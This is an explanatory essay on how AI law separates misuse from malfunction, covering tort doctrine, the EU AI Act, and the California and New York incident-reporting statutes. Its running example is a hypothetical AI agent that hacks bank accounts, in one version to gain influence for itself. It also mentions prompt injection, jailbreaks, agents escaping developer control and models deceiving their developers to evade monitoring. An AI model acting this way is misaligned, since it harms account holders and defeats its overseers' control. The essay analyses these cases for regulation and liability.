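# Replacing the split between misuse and malfunction in AI law: the costs for regulation and liability

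## The two categories and the legal ideas they rest on

Governments, researchers and AI companies often sort the harm that artificial intelligence (AI) causes by its source. In misuse, or malicious use, a person uses a system to do damage, as when a fraudster clones a company director's voice. In malfunction, the system goes wrong although its user meant no harm, as when a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice. Some statutes and court doctrines make the same distinction, and put different duties on developers, the companies that build AI systems, depending on which of the two caused the harm. The distinction becomes hard to draw when a system can act by itself over many steps, because a person's instruction and the system's own behaviour may both contribute to one injury.

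### How two reports sort the risks

The best-known version of the split is in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence on general-purpose AI (systems that can do many kinds of task) by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026). They define malicious use as a person's deliberate use of an AI system to cause harm. The four risks in this category are fake content for crimes such as fraud and blackmail, manipulation of people's beliefs, cyberattacks, and help with biological or chemical weapons.

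Their definition of malfunction starts from the system, which fails or behaves in an unexpected and harmful way. It covers two risks of very different sizes. "Reliability challenges" are everyday failures such as invented court precedents and faulty code. "Loss of control" means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues wrote, based on evidence from before December 2025, that current systems lacked the capabilities for this. In July 2026 AI agents under test at OpenAI acted outside their developer's control and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI wrote in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) that the conditions for loss of control had by then come together "in a real system".

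Systemic risks, the remaining category, come from the widespread deployment of AI across society and the economy. Bengio and colleagues discuss two, disruption of labour markets and the weakening of people's ability to make their own choices. Demand for freelance writing and translation fell sharply after the release of ChatGPT, for example. No one attacked the translators and no product broke; thousands of customers each made a lawful purchase. There is no single wrongdoer to name, which is why this category matters much less for liability than the other two. (The EU AI Act uses "systemic risk" in another sense, for large-scale harm from general-purpose models.)

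The contents of the categories have already changed once. The first edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) used the same three headings but listed bias among the malfunctions, and privacy and copyright among the systemic risks. The second edition has a narrower scope and leaves these out.

Bengio and colleagues warn that the categories are not "exhaustive or mutually exclusive", and their own chapters contain cases that fall under both. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a website or database, and an agent that reads them acts against its user's wishes. This involves both a malicious person and a system that fails. They also consider, in the section on loss of control, that someone might deliberately instruct a system to undermine human control, which by their definition would be malicious use.

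Google DeepMind's researchers divide the field differently. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, describe four areas:

- Misuse: the user instructs the system to cause harm, against the developer's intent.
- Misalignment: the system knowingly causes harm that the developer did not intend. "Knowingly" has a very broad sense here and includes biases that the system picked up in training.
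- Mistakes: the system causes harm without any such knowledge.
- Structural risks: the harm comes from the interaction of many people, organisations or AI systems, and no single one is at fault.

DeepMind's definition of "misuse" is narrower than the definition of "malicious use" in the *International AI Safety Report*, because it excludes anything the developer intended. If a company built an AI system for criminals and sold it to them, their crimes would be malicious use under the report's definition but not misuse under DeepMind's.

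Shah and colleagues grouped the risks by remedy, because the safeguards against a hostile human differ from those against a hostile AI system. They add that "this is not a categorization" and that the groups can overlap, as when a misaligned system recruits a malicious person to help smuggle out its own weights (the numbers that make up the model). In such cases, they mainly advise applying the safeguards from both areas.

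That advice works for engineers. Overlap also does little damage in a scientific review, where the writers can discuss prompt injection in two chapters. Bengio and colleagues make no specific policy recommendations and note only that deciding who is liable for harm by AI agents is a further challenge for policymakers. Overlap causes more trouble when legislators borrow the headings. Suppose a statute made developers pay for failures of their systems but not for crimes by their users. A judge would then have to put every prompt injection under one heading or the other, and the victim's compensation would depend on the choice.

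### The money-making agent

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) includes a short story, written for an experiment on blame, that is a convenient test case. In the story, someone uses an AI agent, a system that plans and carries out tasks with little supervision. The agent hacks into bank accounts and the account holders lose money. The story's three versions differ in who chose the goal and who chose the means.

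| Version | Who chose the goal | Who chose the means | Closest category |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user orders the hacking | User | User | Malicious use |
| The user only asks for money | User | Agent | Neither fits well |
| The agent pursues its own goal | Agent | Agent | Malfunction |

A user who orders the agent to hack the banks commits malicious use under any definition, and the agent is roughly like a burglar's tool, though one may still ask why it obeyed. In the opposite case, the agent infers from its dealings with the user that money would increase its influence in society, and it hacks the banks to get some, although the user never wanted this. Bengio and colleagues count this as a malfunction, and Shah and colleagues count it as misalignment.

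The middle version, where the user only asks for money, fits neither category well. It isn't malicious use, because there is no malice in the request. Malfunction fits better, since neither the user nor the developer intended the theft, but the agent did produce money, as the user had asked, by a route that the instruction left open. Bengio and colleagues describe reliability as the extent to which a system works as its developer or user intends, and an instruction as vague as "make money" gives little intention to measure against. DeepMind's scheme would classify the case by whether the system "knew" that its developer would object, which would be hard to prove in court.

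Calling a case a "malfunction" also leaves out the user, who picked the goal and may have left the agent to run unsupervised. Small changes in the user's instruction matter. "Make money" is innocent, "make money by Friday, whatever it takes" is reckless, and "make money and don't tell me how" is close to an order to steal. It is difficult to say at what point between these instructions the case stops being a malfunction.

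According to *Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (2026), tort law (the law of compensation for injuries) as it applies to AI depends on how much control the user had over the output and how far the developer could foresee the uses and harms. A person who prompts a chatbot and edits its text has control and usually carries the responsibility. Agents cause this trouble because they reduce both the user's control and the developer's ability to foresee harm. The user in the middle version did not choose the hacking, and the developer could hardly have predicted it.

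The point about developers seems too generous to them. Bengio and colleagues describe a well-known failure in which an AI system literally pursues a stated goal that poorly captures what people want. A developer who knows this literature can foresee that some agent will take an illegal shortcut to a broad goal, even if nobody could name the bank. So it matters a great deal how precisely the law requires the developer to have foreseen the harm.

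Carro and Lagnado's participants blamed the user more when the user ordered the hacking and the AI more in the other two versions. These intuitions do not settle who should be liable, because an AI system has no money and nobody can sue it.

### Duties, fault and causes

Before a dangerous product is released, legislators can require the developer to test it, document it and build in safeguards, and a regulator can fine a developer that neglects these duties even if no one has been harmed. After an injury, the victim can sue for damages, and whoever must pay them is liable. The duties before release depend on predicting how people will use the system and how it might fail, while liability depends on working out what happened. A lawmaker can build the split between misuse and malfunction into either set of rules, so an error in the categories can do damage in both.

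The most familiar ground for liability is negligence. The victim has to show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) contains the argument that developers, as experts, probably face a higher standard than everyday users. It also gives a formula, which not all scholars accept, for when a lack of care counts as negligent:

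P × L > B

Here P is the probability of the harm, L is the size of the loss and B is the burden, or cost, of preventing it. Say that a check on bank logins would cost the developer $200,000, and that without it there is a 1 in 100 chance that agents will steal $50 million. The expected loss is $500,000, so a developer who leaves out the check is negligent. P is very hard to estimate for behaviour that no one has yet seen.

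Carro and Lagnado wrote other variants of their story that show how much the evidence matters. In one, the developer learned from its own pre-release tests that the AI could attack banks, but released it anyway to beat its competitors, which is close to a textbook case of negligence. In another, the developer skipped the tests, and a victim might have to prove what the tests would have shown.

Strict liability removes the need to prove fault. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) explains that American tort law adopted it for defective products from the mid-twentieth century because injured people had such difficulty proving that a manufacturer had been negligent. The victim must still show that the product was defective, meaning less safe than the law requires. According to *Operational Agency* (2026), most American courts judge a product's design by a risk-utility test, under which the availability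 of a feasible, less risky design is evidence of a defect. Some courts also allow a consumer-expectations test, under which a product is defective if it was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. A money-making agent that could easily have asked for approval before logging in to a bank might fail both tests. Because the risk-utility test brings back much of the weighing of costs that belongs to negligence, strict liability for design is less strict than its name suggests.

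A defect is different from a malfunction. A system can malfunction without being defective if no reasonable design would have prevented the failure. It can also be defective while doing what a criminal asks, if the developer could cheaply have made it refuse. According to *Acting with AI* (2026), defect law is easier to apply to AI that works as a bounded tool than to a system with extended authority to plan.

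Harm is foreseeable if a reasonable person in the defendant's position could have expected it. Foreseeability limits both negligence and product liability. *Fluid Agency in AI Systems* notes that manufacturers are generally not responsible for misuse that they could not reasonably foresee. Conversely, an AI developer cannot escape liability simply by showing that a user misused the system, because the misuse may have been foreseeable. For example, a developer can easily foresee that someone will ask a capable agent to rob a bank.

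Causation raises a further difficulty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* lists among its basic questions how far causation in law differs from causation in science and everyday life. In the everyday sense, the developer who released the agent and the user who ordered the hacking both caused the theft, since it would not have happened unless both had acted. Lawyers have to decide whether both should be liable, and one of their tools is the intervening cause, a later act that comes between the defendant's conduct and the injury. According to the legal publisher Nolo, such an act by a third person can reduce or eliminate the earlier party's liability. The usual test is again foreseeability. Barbri, a US bar exam preparation company, teaches that a foreseeable later act usually leaves the first party liable, while an unforeseeable crime is more likely to break the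 chain of causation.

A developer can use this doctrine when a user orders the hacking. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* anticipates the same argument about users who "jailbreak" a model by tricking it into ignoring its safeguards. The doctrine works less well when the user only asks the agent for money, because the agent, which is the developer's own product, then commits the act that looks criminal.

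### Two opposed claims about grading

One proposed solution is to replace the two categories with features that come in degrees, such as how autonomously the system acted or how specific the user's instruction was. Whether this would help is disputed.

The objection to grading is that it would blur who must answer for the harm. In *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) object to how people talked about the Hugging Face incident. They argue that company decision-makers set the goals and the guardrails, and that investigators who start from the model's behaviour risk making the company's defence for it. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, likewise complain that talk of misalignment shifts culpability from companies to the model.

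The same worry applies to graded scales, though neither article is about them. A scale for how much the system decided by itself makes the model's behaviour central to the case, and a high score gives both the developer and the user a reason to pay less. With more scales, each defendant will find one that helps. The worry also counts against the existing category of malfunction, which describes the model's behaviour just as much and can be just as convenient for a company.

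The case for grading responsibility is that the binary lets each party blame the other. Dobbe (2025), in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, criticised the first *International AI Safety Report* for describing malfunctions as harm that users did not intend. He argued that this description leaves it unclear whose intentions matter and can shift responsibility to lay users for faults that only the developer could have foreseen. Developers can also shift responsibility by blaming a user's instructions. In the middle version of the bank story, the developer says that the user gave a reckless order and walked away, and the user says that the system chose the crime. Both are partly right. If the law allows only one label, the account holders could sue the developer and lose because the court sees misuse, then sue the user and lose because another court sees a malfunction. With graded responsibility,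 each defendant could owe part of the damages.

Reasonable care and foreseeability are already matters of degree, so a judge who applies them does not have to choose between misuse and malfunction. Grading would therefore change little in an ordinary negligence case. Its dangers and benefits would both be greatest where a statute sets out the two categories.

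## How the EU AI Act assigns duties to developers and users

The EU AI Act, the European Union's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence, mostly does not have separate rules for malicious use and malfunction, although it is commonly said to. For high-risk systems, the Act distinguishes uses that the developer could reasonably have expected from uses that the developer could not, and a crime can be either. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must address the largest risks, whatever their cause. Under one new ban, which began to apply on 2 December 2026, a user's intent is decisive, but developers face a different test.

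Public authorities enforce the Act. They can order a company to change a system, withdraw it from the market or pay a fine. But the Act does not entitle a person to damages if, for example, an AI agent empties their bank account. A separate law, the Product Liability Directive, covers compensation for defective products.

*Article 3*, in the European Commission's official online edition of the Act, defines a "provider" as a person or organisation that develops a system or model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. A "deployer" uses a system under its own authority, except in "a personal non-professional activity". Private users are therefore not deployers and have practically no duties under the Act, even if they intend harm. The article's roughly seventy definitions do not include malicious use or malfunction, although the word "malfunctioning" appears in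 the definitions of a product's safety component and of the serious incidents that developers must report.

### Foreseeable misuse in high-risk systems

High-risk systems are either parts of products that EU law already regulates, such as medical devices, or systems for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act. These uses include employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, according to the National Law Review. A program that ranks job applicants would be a typical high-risk system.

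Under Article 3, the program's intended purpose is the use that its developer specifies in the instructions, technical documents, advertising and sales statements. A developer that advertises a tool for every personnel decision therefore cannot use the manual to exclude most of those decisions from the intended purpose.

Reasonably foreseeable misuse is use outside the intended purpose that "may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems". The definition does not mention malice. A tired manager who uses the interview rankings to decide whom to dismiss misuses the program in this sense. So does a manager who deliberately uses it to reject older applicants, if a reasonable developer would have expected someone to try. The reference to other systems seems to cover misuse that no person chose, such as when another company's AI agent feeds the program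 data it cannot handle.

*Article 9*, in the same official edition, requires a risk management process throughout the life of a high-risk system. The developer has to:

- (a) identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks when people use the system for its intended purpose;
- (b) evaluate the risks of that use and of reasonably foreseeable misuse;
- (c) evaluate other risks that come to light after release;
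- (d) adopt measures against the risks "identified pursuant to point (a)".

The company has to cover both malfunctions, such as the program misreading foreign diplomas, and misuse, such as a manager abusing the rankings, in the same assessment. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (July 2026), which amended the Act, likewise puts unpredictable model behaviour and vulnerability to attacks by outsiders in a single list of risks that the high-risk requirements address.

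Developers must probably act on the risks of foreseeable misuse that they evaluate, although step (d), read literally, covers only the risks from step (a), which arise in intended use. A later paragraph of Article 9 requires developers to eliminate or reduce the risks identified and evaluated under the whole list, as far as technically feasible. Recital 65, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the start of the Act, also refers to measures against foreseeable misuse, though it adds that these should not require special extra training of the system. Still, a company facing a fine would surely quote step (d) to argue that it could evaluate a foreseeable misuse and do nothing about it. Article 9 does not apply until December 2027, so no court has settled the point.

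Step (b) does not cover misuse that no reasonable developer would have predicted, whether or not the user was a criminal. Under step (c), however, the developer must evaluate risks that appear in the data from actual use, and misuse that was unforeseeable at first may soon become foreseeable. Article 9 also leaves out risks that the developer cannot reasonably reduce through design or technical information. *Risk Management System*, a guide for engineers, gives a broader reading, on which the developer must also assess use by a malicious actor outside the intended purpose. The text of Article 9 supports this only if the malicious use is foreseeable or has already occurred in practice.

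The deployer's duties do not depend on malice either. *Article 26* requires deployers of high-risk systems to take measures to ensure they follow the instructions for use. Steptoe's *Obligations for Deployers of High-risk AI systems* (2024), a law firm's summary, adds that they must appoint competent overseers, check data quality, monitor the system's operation, and warn others and stop using the system if a risk appears. The careless manager and the prejudiced one could both put their employer in breach. The developer could also be in breach if it ignored a misuse it should have expected.

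### When a deployer becomes the provider

The most binary rule in this part of the Act is *Article 25*. Under it, a deployer or other company becomes the provider of a high-risk system, with all of a provider's duties, if it does any of these things:

- It puts its own name on a high-risk system.
- It substantially modifies a high-risk system, which remains high-risk.
- It changes the intended purpose of some other system, such as a general chatbot, so that the system becomes high-risk.

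The original developer then stops being the provider of that specific system, so an employer that turns a general chatbot into a program for ranking applicants must run the Article 9 process itself. Under Article 3, a modification is substantial only if the original developer did not foresee or plan it in the assessment before release and it either changes the system's intended purpose or affects its compliance.

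Because the new provider may know little about the model inside the chatbot, the omnibus spelled out what the original developer must still provide: technical documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. A developer that fails to do so can be fined. However, this duty does not apply if the developer has "clearly specified" that nobody may change its system into a high-risk one. A sentence in the terms of service may be enough, and many developers will presumably include one. An employer that ignores it then has a provider's duties without the documents it needs to fulfil them.

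*Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026), from the European think tank CERRE, describes real supply chains as often far more complex and dynamic than the roles in the Act. Dishonesty makes the problem worse. Under Article 25, a swindler who turns a chatbot into a fake credit-scoring service becomes the provider of that service, and the original developer stops being its provider. The Act then clearly assigns the provider's duties, including risk management, to the swindler, who will not perform them.

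### A ban with two tests

The omnibus adds a prohibition covering AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The prohibition treats developers and deployers differently but does not shift the duty from one to the other.

A developer may not put such a system on the market if the system's intended purpose is to generate the material. It also may not do so if the material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that requires no significant technical modification, and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. The safeguards must account for foreseeable misuse, including foreseeable ways to bypass them. A deployer breaks the ban only by using a system for the purpose of generating the material.

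If an advertising agency deliberately evades the filter of an ordinary image generator to make such pictures, the agency breaks the ban because of its purpose. Whether the developer also breaks it depends on how easily others could have evaded the filter and on what the developer did to prevent this. The agency cannot use the filter's weakness as a defence, and its guilt does not excuse the developer. If an employee generates such a picture by accident, the agency has not broken the ban, but the developer still may have.

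This handles mixed cases better than a choice between misuse and malfunction does. Malice is relevant to the party that may have had it, while the developer's part of the test depends on foreseeability and the quality of its precautions. Whether those precautions are good enough is also largely a matter of degree. According to the recitals of the omnibus, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the outcome or "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood. The ban does not cover a private individual who makes the pictures at home, because that person is not a deployer. Only other law, mainly criminal law, can apply to that person.

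### One duty for the most powerful models

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which companies can build into many different systems. The strictest rules apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning risks that are specific to the most advanced capabilities and can have large effects on the EU market, public health, security or society. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

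According to *Recital 110*, systemic risks increase with a model's capabilities and reach, and also depend on conditions of misuse, reliability, autonomy and access to tools. The recital lists deliberate misuse alongside "unintended issues of control", in which a model does not do what people intended. This is the closest the Act comes to the two categories in the *International AI Safety Report*, and it may be one source of the claim that the Act separates them.

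But a recital only helps to interpret the law. The binding duties are in Article 55, which does not repeat the distinction. It requires the developer to evaluate the model and run adversarial tests on it, to assess and mitigate systemic risks from its development, release or use, to report serious incidents, and to protect the model against theft and intrusion. It makes no exception for harm that a criminal causes by using the model. In a set of questions and answers, the European Commission lists both easier development of chemical and biological weapons and loss of control over autonomous models as examples of systemic risk.

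The duty covers only systemic risks. A single theft, even a large one, hardly qualifies, although the capability behind it may. Article 3 also excludes models that a company uses only for research or development before putting them on the market, which fits poorly with the duty to deal with risks from development. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test in July 2026, whether the duty applied may have depended on whether the underlying model was already on the market in Europe.

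### Capabilities, propensities and affordances

The details of how to comply with Article 55 are in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted with the Commission's support and which appeared in July 2025. Companies choose whether to sign it. Its Safety and Security chapter, for models with systemic risk, describes the sources of risk in an appendix:

- Capabilities are what a model can do, such as attacking computer systems, making long-range plans or evading human oversight.
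- Propensities are what a model tends to do. Examples are misalignment with human intent, unreliable performance and "lawlessness", which means acting without reasonable regard for the legal duties that a person in the same position would have.
- Affordances are features of a model's situation that affect what it can bring about. They include its access to tools, the level of human oversight, the number of users and the ease with which someone could remove the safeguards.

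In the case of the money-making agent, the ability to get through a bank's security is a capability, and a readiness to break the law to reach a goal is a propensity. A web browser, a store of passwords and the lack of supervision once the user has gone to bed are affordances. The scheme treats the malicious user as one more circumstance, because under the appendix developers are to consider how many people might want to misuse the model, how capable they are and what motivates them.

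The Code already uses a graded scheme in which the duties stay with the developer. The developer estimates how probable and how severe the harm is, and defines tiers of risk in measurable terms, mainly by capability. It then decides, with a margin of safety, whether the risk is acceptable. If not, it has to reduce the risk before going ahead.

That combination partly answers the objection that a high autonomy score would give every defendant a reason to pay less. Under the Code, a high score gives the developer more work, which it cannot pass to anyone else. But the Code does not require anyone to divide a sum of money, so a scale that may be harmless for deciding how careful one company must be could still be harmful when two companies use it to dispute how much each owes.

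The Code's grading and strictness are also limited. These provisions apply only to models classed as having systemic risk, and the tiers are discrete steps that each company defines for itself. Signing the Code also has limited legal effect. According to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026), only harmonised standards (official technical standards that the EU has endorsed) give a company the legal presumption that it complies. The Commission had not yet requested such standards for general-purpose models.

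Assigning duties to a fixed party has a further weakness because other companies often control the affordances. A small firm might rent a powerful model, connect it to a browser and a password store, and sell the result as a money-making agent. *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) divides the supply chain into model providers, fine-tuners, integrators and deployers, and the small firm would be an integrator. Article 55 applies to the model's developer, who may never have seen the agent. The small firm decided how much access the agent would have and how closely anyone would watch it, but it has no comparable duty unless the agent counts as high-risk.

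### The money-making agent under the Act

In the first version of the story, the user orders the agent to hack bank accounts. In the second, the user only asks it for money. In the third, the user doesn't want money, and the agent pursues its own goal. For all three, we assume that one company made both the agent and its model, that the model has systemic risk, and that the user is a private person.

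The user has no duties under the Act in any version. Someone who orders the theft commits a crime under national law, but is not a deployer, because the use is non-professional. That would be harder to say of a gang that hacks for a living, but it makes little difference, as the main duties of deployers are for high-risk systems. A company user would have to support its staff's "AI literacy", their understanding of the systems they work with. Since the omnibus, it no longer has to ensure a sufficient level of it.

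A general agent for raising money is probably not high-risk, because Annex III does not list this use, but it could be if it assessed people's creditworthiness in the process. *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*, a bulletin from the law firm Paul, Weiss, reports that the Commission has issued draft guidelines on high-risk classification, so the boundary may become clearer.

The developer has the same duty under Article 55 in all three versions. Only the event's place in the developer's risk assessment changes. The table also lists the duties the developer and a company using the agent would have if the agent were high-risk.

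| Version | Main concern in the developer's assessment now | Duties if the agent were high-risk |
|---|---|---|
| The user orders the hacking | Help with cyberattacks | Developer: evaluate and reduce the misuse if foreseeable. Deployer: follow the instructions, which it has broken |
| The user only asks for money | Cyberattacks and lawless behaviour | Developer: identify and reduce the risk as part of intended use. Deployer: oversee and monitor the agent |
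| The agent pursues its own goal | Loss of control | Developer: identify and reduce the risk if known or foreseeable. Deployer: oversee the agent, stop it and warn others |

The middle version was hard to label as misuse or malfunction, but it is fairly easy to handle under the Act. Raising money is the agent's intended purpose, so an illegal way of raising it is a risk of intended use. The developer would have to address that risk even on the narrowest reading of Article 9. The oddity in step (d) could matter instead in the version where the user orders the hacking.

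An authority would have to show that the developer's assessment or safeguards were inadequate, because the theft alone does not prove that the developer broke the law. Any fine would go to public funds, so the account holders would still have to sue for compensation.

### Dates and fines as of December 2026

The omnibus postponed the high-risk rules because the technical standards and the national authorities were not ready. The present timetable is as follows.

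| Date | What begins to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The original bans and the AI literacy duty |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models, without fines for their developers |
| 2 August 2026 | Those fines, and most of the remaining rules |
| 2 December 2026 | The ban on AI for non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for the uses in Annex III (previously August 2026) |
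| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products |

Articles 9, 25 and 26 are among the postponed rules. High-risk systems already on the market when these rules begin to apply are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The duties for general-purpose models already apply, although models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Mills (2026) notes in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* that the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body for these models, received its powers over them in August 2026.

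The new ban in the omnibus is a real change to the division of duties between developers and users, and it applies the idea of foreseeable misuse a year before the high-risk rules do. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the omnibus changes "more cosmetic than real" and thinks the EU has only gained time. This may be right as a complaint about the burden of the high-risk rules.

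The maximum fine for a prohibited practice is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, as Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027*. Developers and deployers who breach the high-risk duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3%, and Article 101 sets the same maximum for developers of general-purpose models. Supplying misleading information carries a fine of up to €7.5 million or 1%. The higher figure applies to large companies and the lower to small ones. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million for breaching Article 55. A deployer with a turnover of €2 million could be fined at most €60,000 for ignoring the instructions of a high-risk system.

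The omnibus also put the AI Office in charge of most systems built by the same company as their underlying model, which would include the money-making agent. To force such a company to comply, the AI Office can add penalties of up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day of delay.

These fines are maximum amounts. When an authority sets a fine for a breach of the rules on AI systems, Article 99 requires it to consider how grave the breach was, how responsible the company was given the precautions it took, and whether it acted intentionally or negligently. The authority therefore considers intent and degree of responsibility when it sets the fine, after it has decided who had the duty and who broke it.

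### If foreseeability came in degrees

Under Article 9, a misuse is either reasonably foreseeable or not. Once it counts as foreseeable, almost everything else is already a matter of degree. Article 3 defines risk as the combination of the probability and severity of harm, and the developer must reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level. Teichmann's *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* proposes criteria for calibrating these requirements. Grading foreseeability as well would remove the initial yes-or-no question. The developer would consider every misuse anyone had thought of and give each attention in proportion to its probability and severity.

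A graded test would help with rare but very harmful misuse. Suppose that each year there is a 1 in 10 chance that managers will misuse the ranking program and cost applicants €100,000, and a 1 in 1,000 chance that a criminal will use it to extract private files, at a cost of €50 million. The expected annual losses are €10,000 and €50,000. An authority that took "reasonably foreseeable" to mean "likely" would leave out the criminal's misuse, although its expected cost is five times as high. A graded test would include it. The gain is smaller if authorities already treat a well-known danger as foreseeable even when it is improbable, which seems to be the more sensible reading.

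A graded test would reduce legal certainty. A developer needs to know when its risk assessment is complete, but under a graded test it could always consider another improbable misuse. After a disaster, an authority could easily say that the developer gave the relevant misuse too little weight. Standards could help by listing the misuses to consider for each kind of product, but the European Parliament counted only one standard for the high-risk rules published by October 2026, and it covers quality management. Under a graded test, small developers would therefore have to guess which misuses to consider.

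The present test isn't very certain either, since it depends mostly on how "reasonably" is interpreted. Legislators also accepted "reasonable and adequate" safeguards as the test in the new ban, which carries the highest fines. They reduced the vagueness somewhat by listing examples in the recitals, such as data cleaning, refusal training, content filters and abuse detection. On balance, grading how much a developer must do about each misuse seems workable if the rules come with such examples.

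Responsibility for a duty should not be divided by degree in the same way. Before release, someone has to sign the documents, test the system and answer the regulator's letters. A company that was 40% responsible for the risk assessment would have good reason to wait for the company responsible for the other 60%. Article 25 can put the duty on the wrong party, but the remedy is for the original developer to keep some duties, as it does under the ban on intimate images.

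Even a well-designed graded test in Article 9 would not cover the money-making agent, because Article 9 applies only to systems on the high-risk list. Article 7 contains a graded idea that could help. Before adding a use to Annex III, the Commission must consider how autonomously the system acts and whether a human can override it. But the Commission can add uses only within the areas that the annex already covers, and raising money is not one of them.

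## Which AI incidents must be reported, and under which cause

Under an incident-reporting law, a company must report harm done by an AI system to the authorities by a deadline if the event meets a legal definition. If it does not, the authorities may learn of the event from the news or not at all. The definition can depend on the cause of the harm, its size, or both. In California and New York it depends on both, and in the EU it depends mainly on the kind and seriousness of the harm.

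### California: catastrophic risks and critical safety incidents

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It covers developers of "frontier models", which are trained using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), opens with findings that include a warning of catastrophic risks from both "malicious uses and malfunctions". The binding definitions do not use these words, but whether an event falls under them can depend on what a human did.

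A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of these things:

- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- acting "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" in a cyberattack, or in conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had committed it;
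- evading the control of its developer or user.

Weapons incidents usually involve a malicious person, but that doesn't affect whether they must be reported. For cyberattacks and theft, a malicious person's involvement can decide whether the incident must be reported. Suppose a gang steals $2 billion with a model's help and checks every step. The model had human supervision and did what its users wanted, so the theft probably doesn't have to be reported, unless a court decides that a model "evades" its developer's control whenever a user tricks it past its safeguards. If the gang instead leaves the model to carry out the same theft unsupervised overnight, the theft probably does have to be reported, even though the loss and the developer's safeguards are the same.

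Some mixed cases fit none of the items on the list. Suppose a criminal orders an agent to rob one bank and glances at the screen every hour, and the agent robs ten more. The statute does not specify whose oversight counts or how much is "meaningful", so the developer can argue that the criminal was supervising the agent. The developer can also argue that the agent evaded nobody's control, because the criminal could have stopped it and was happy to take the money. If both arguments succeed, no item covers the ten extra robberies, although neither the criminal nor the developer chose them.

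Developers have to report only "critical safety incidents", of which there are four kinds:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, or alters or removes them, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. This counts only outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", and only if it demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk.

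An analysis by the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025) notes that amendments narrowed some of these categories to events that result in harm, so the requirement of injury was deliberate.

The developer has 15 days from discovering the incident to tell the Governor's Office of Emergency Services. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The report need only give the date, a plain description, the reasons the incident qualifies, and whether the developer was using the model internally. The developer does not have to state who or what caused the incident, even though the cause may have determined whether it had to report.

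### New York and the intervening human

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the insurance publisher IRMI. The bill that the legislature passed in June 2025 included the doctrine of intervening cause. Harm caused by an "intervening human actor" did not count as the developer's unless the developer's activities had contributed substantially to it.

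New York's rule on intervening people very probably did not survive the final amendment. The governor signed that amendment in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. It replaced much of the act's original text with California's, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. California, New York and Illinois now define a critical safety incident identically, according to Arnold and Llerena (2026) in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. California's definition has no clause on intervening people and requires only that the model contribute materially to the harm.

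This is an improvement for mixed cases, since a developer can no longer leave out an incident merely because a criminal was its last cause. But New York also adopted the phrase about meaningful human oversight, so the criminal's role can still exclude a cyberattack or a theft.

New York kept a shorter deadline of 72 hours. A developer will often not know the cause of an incident by then, particularly if someone else has modified its model. Under the governor's signing memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), a developer reporting on a model that an unaffiliated third party has modified may describe the limits of what it knows.

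### Serious incidents in the EU

The EU AI Act uses the term "serious incident". Under Article 3(49), this is "an incident or malfunctioning of an AI system" which causes one of these results, either directly or indirectly:

- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU legal duties that protect fundamental rights;
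- serious harm to property or the environment.

The definition sets no minimum number of victims or sum of money, and it does not mention human oversight. The word "indirectly" allows for a human decision between the system and the harm, as when a program misreads a scan and a doctor then gives the wrong treatment.

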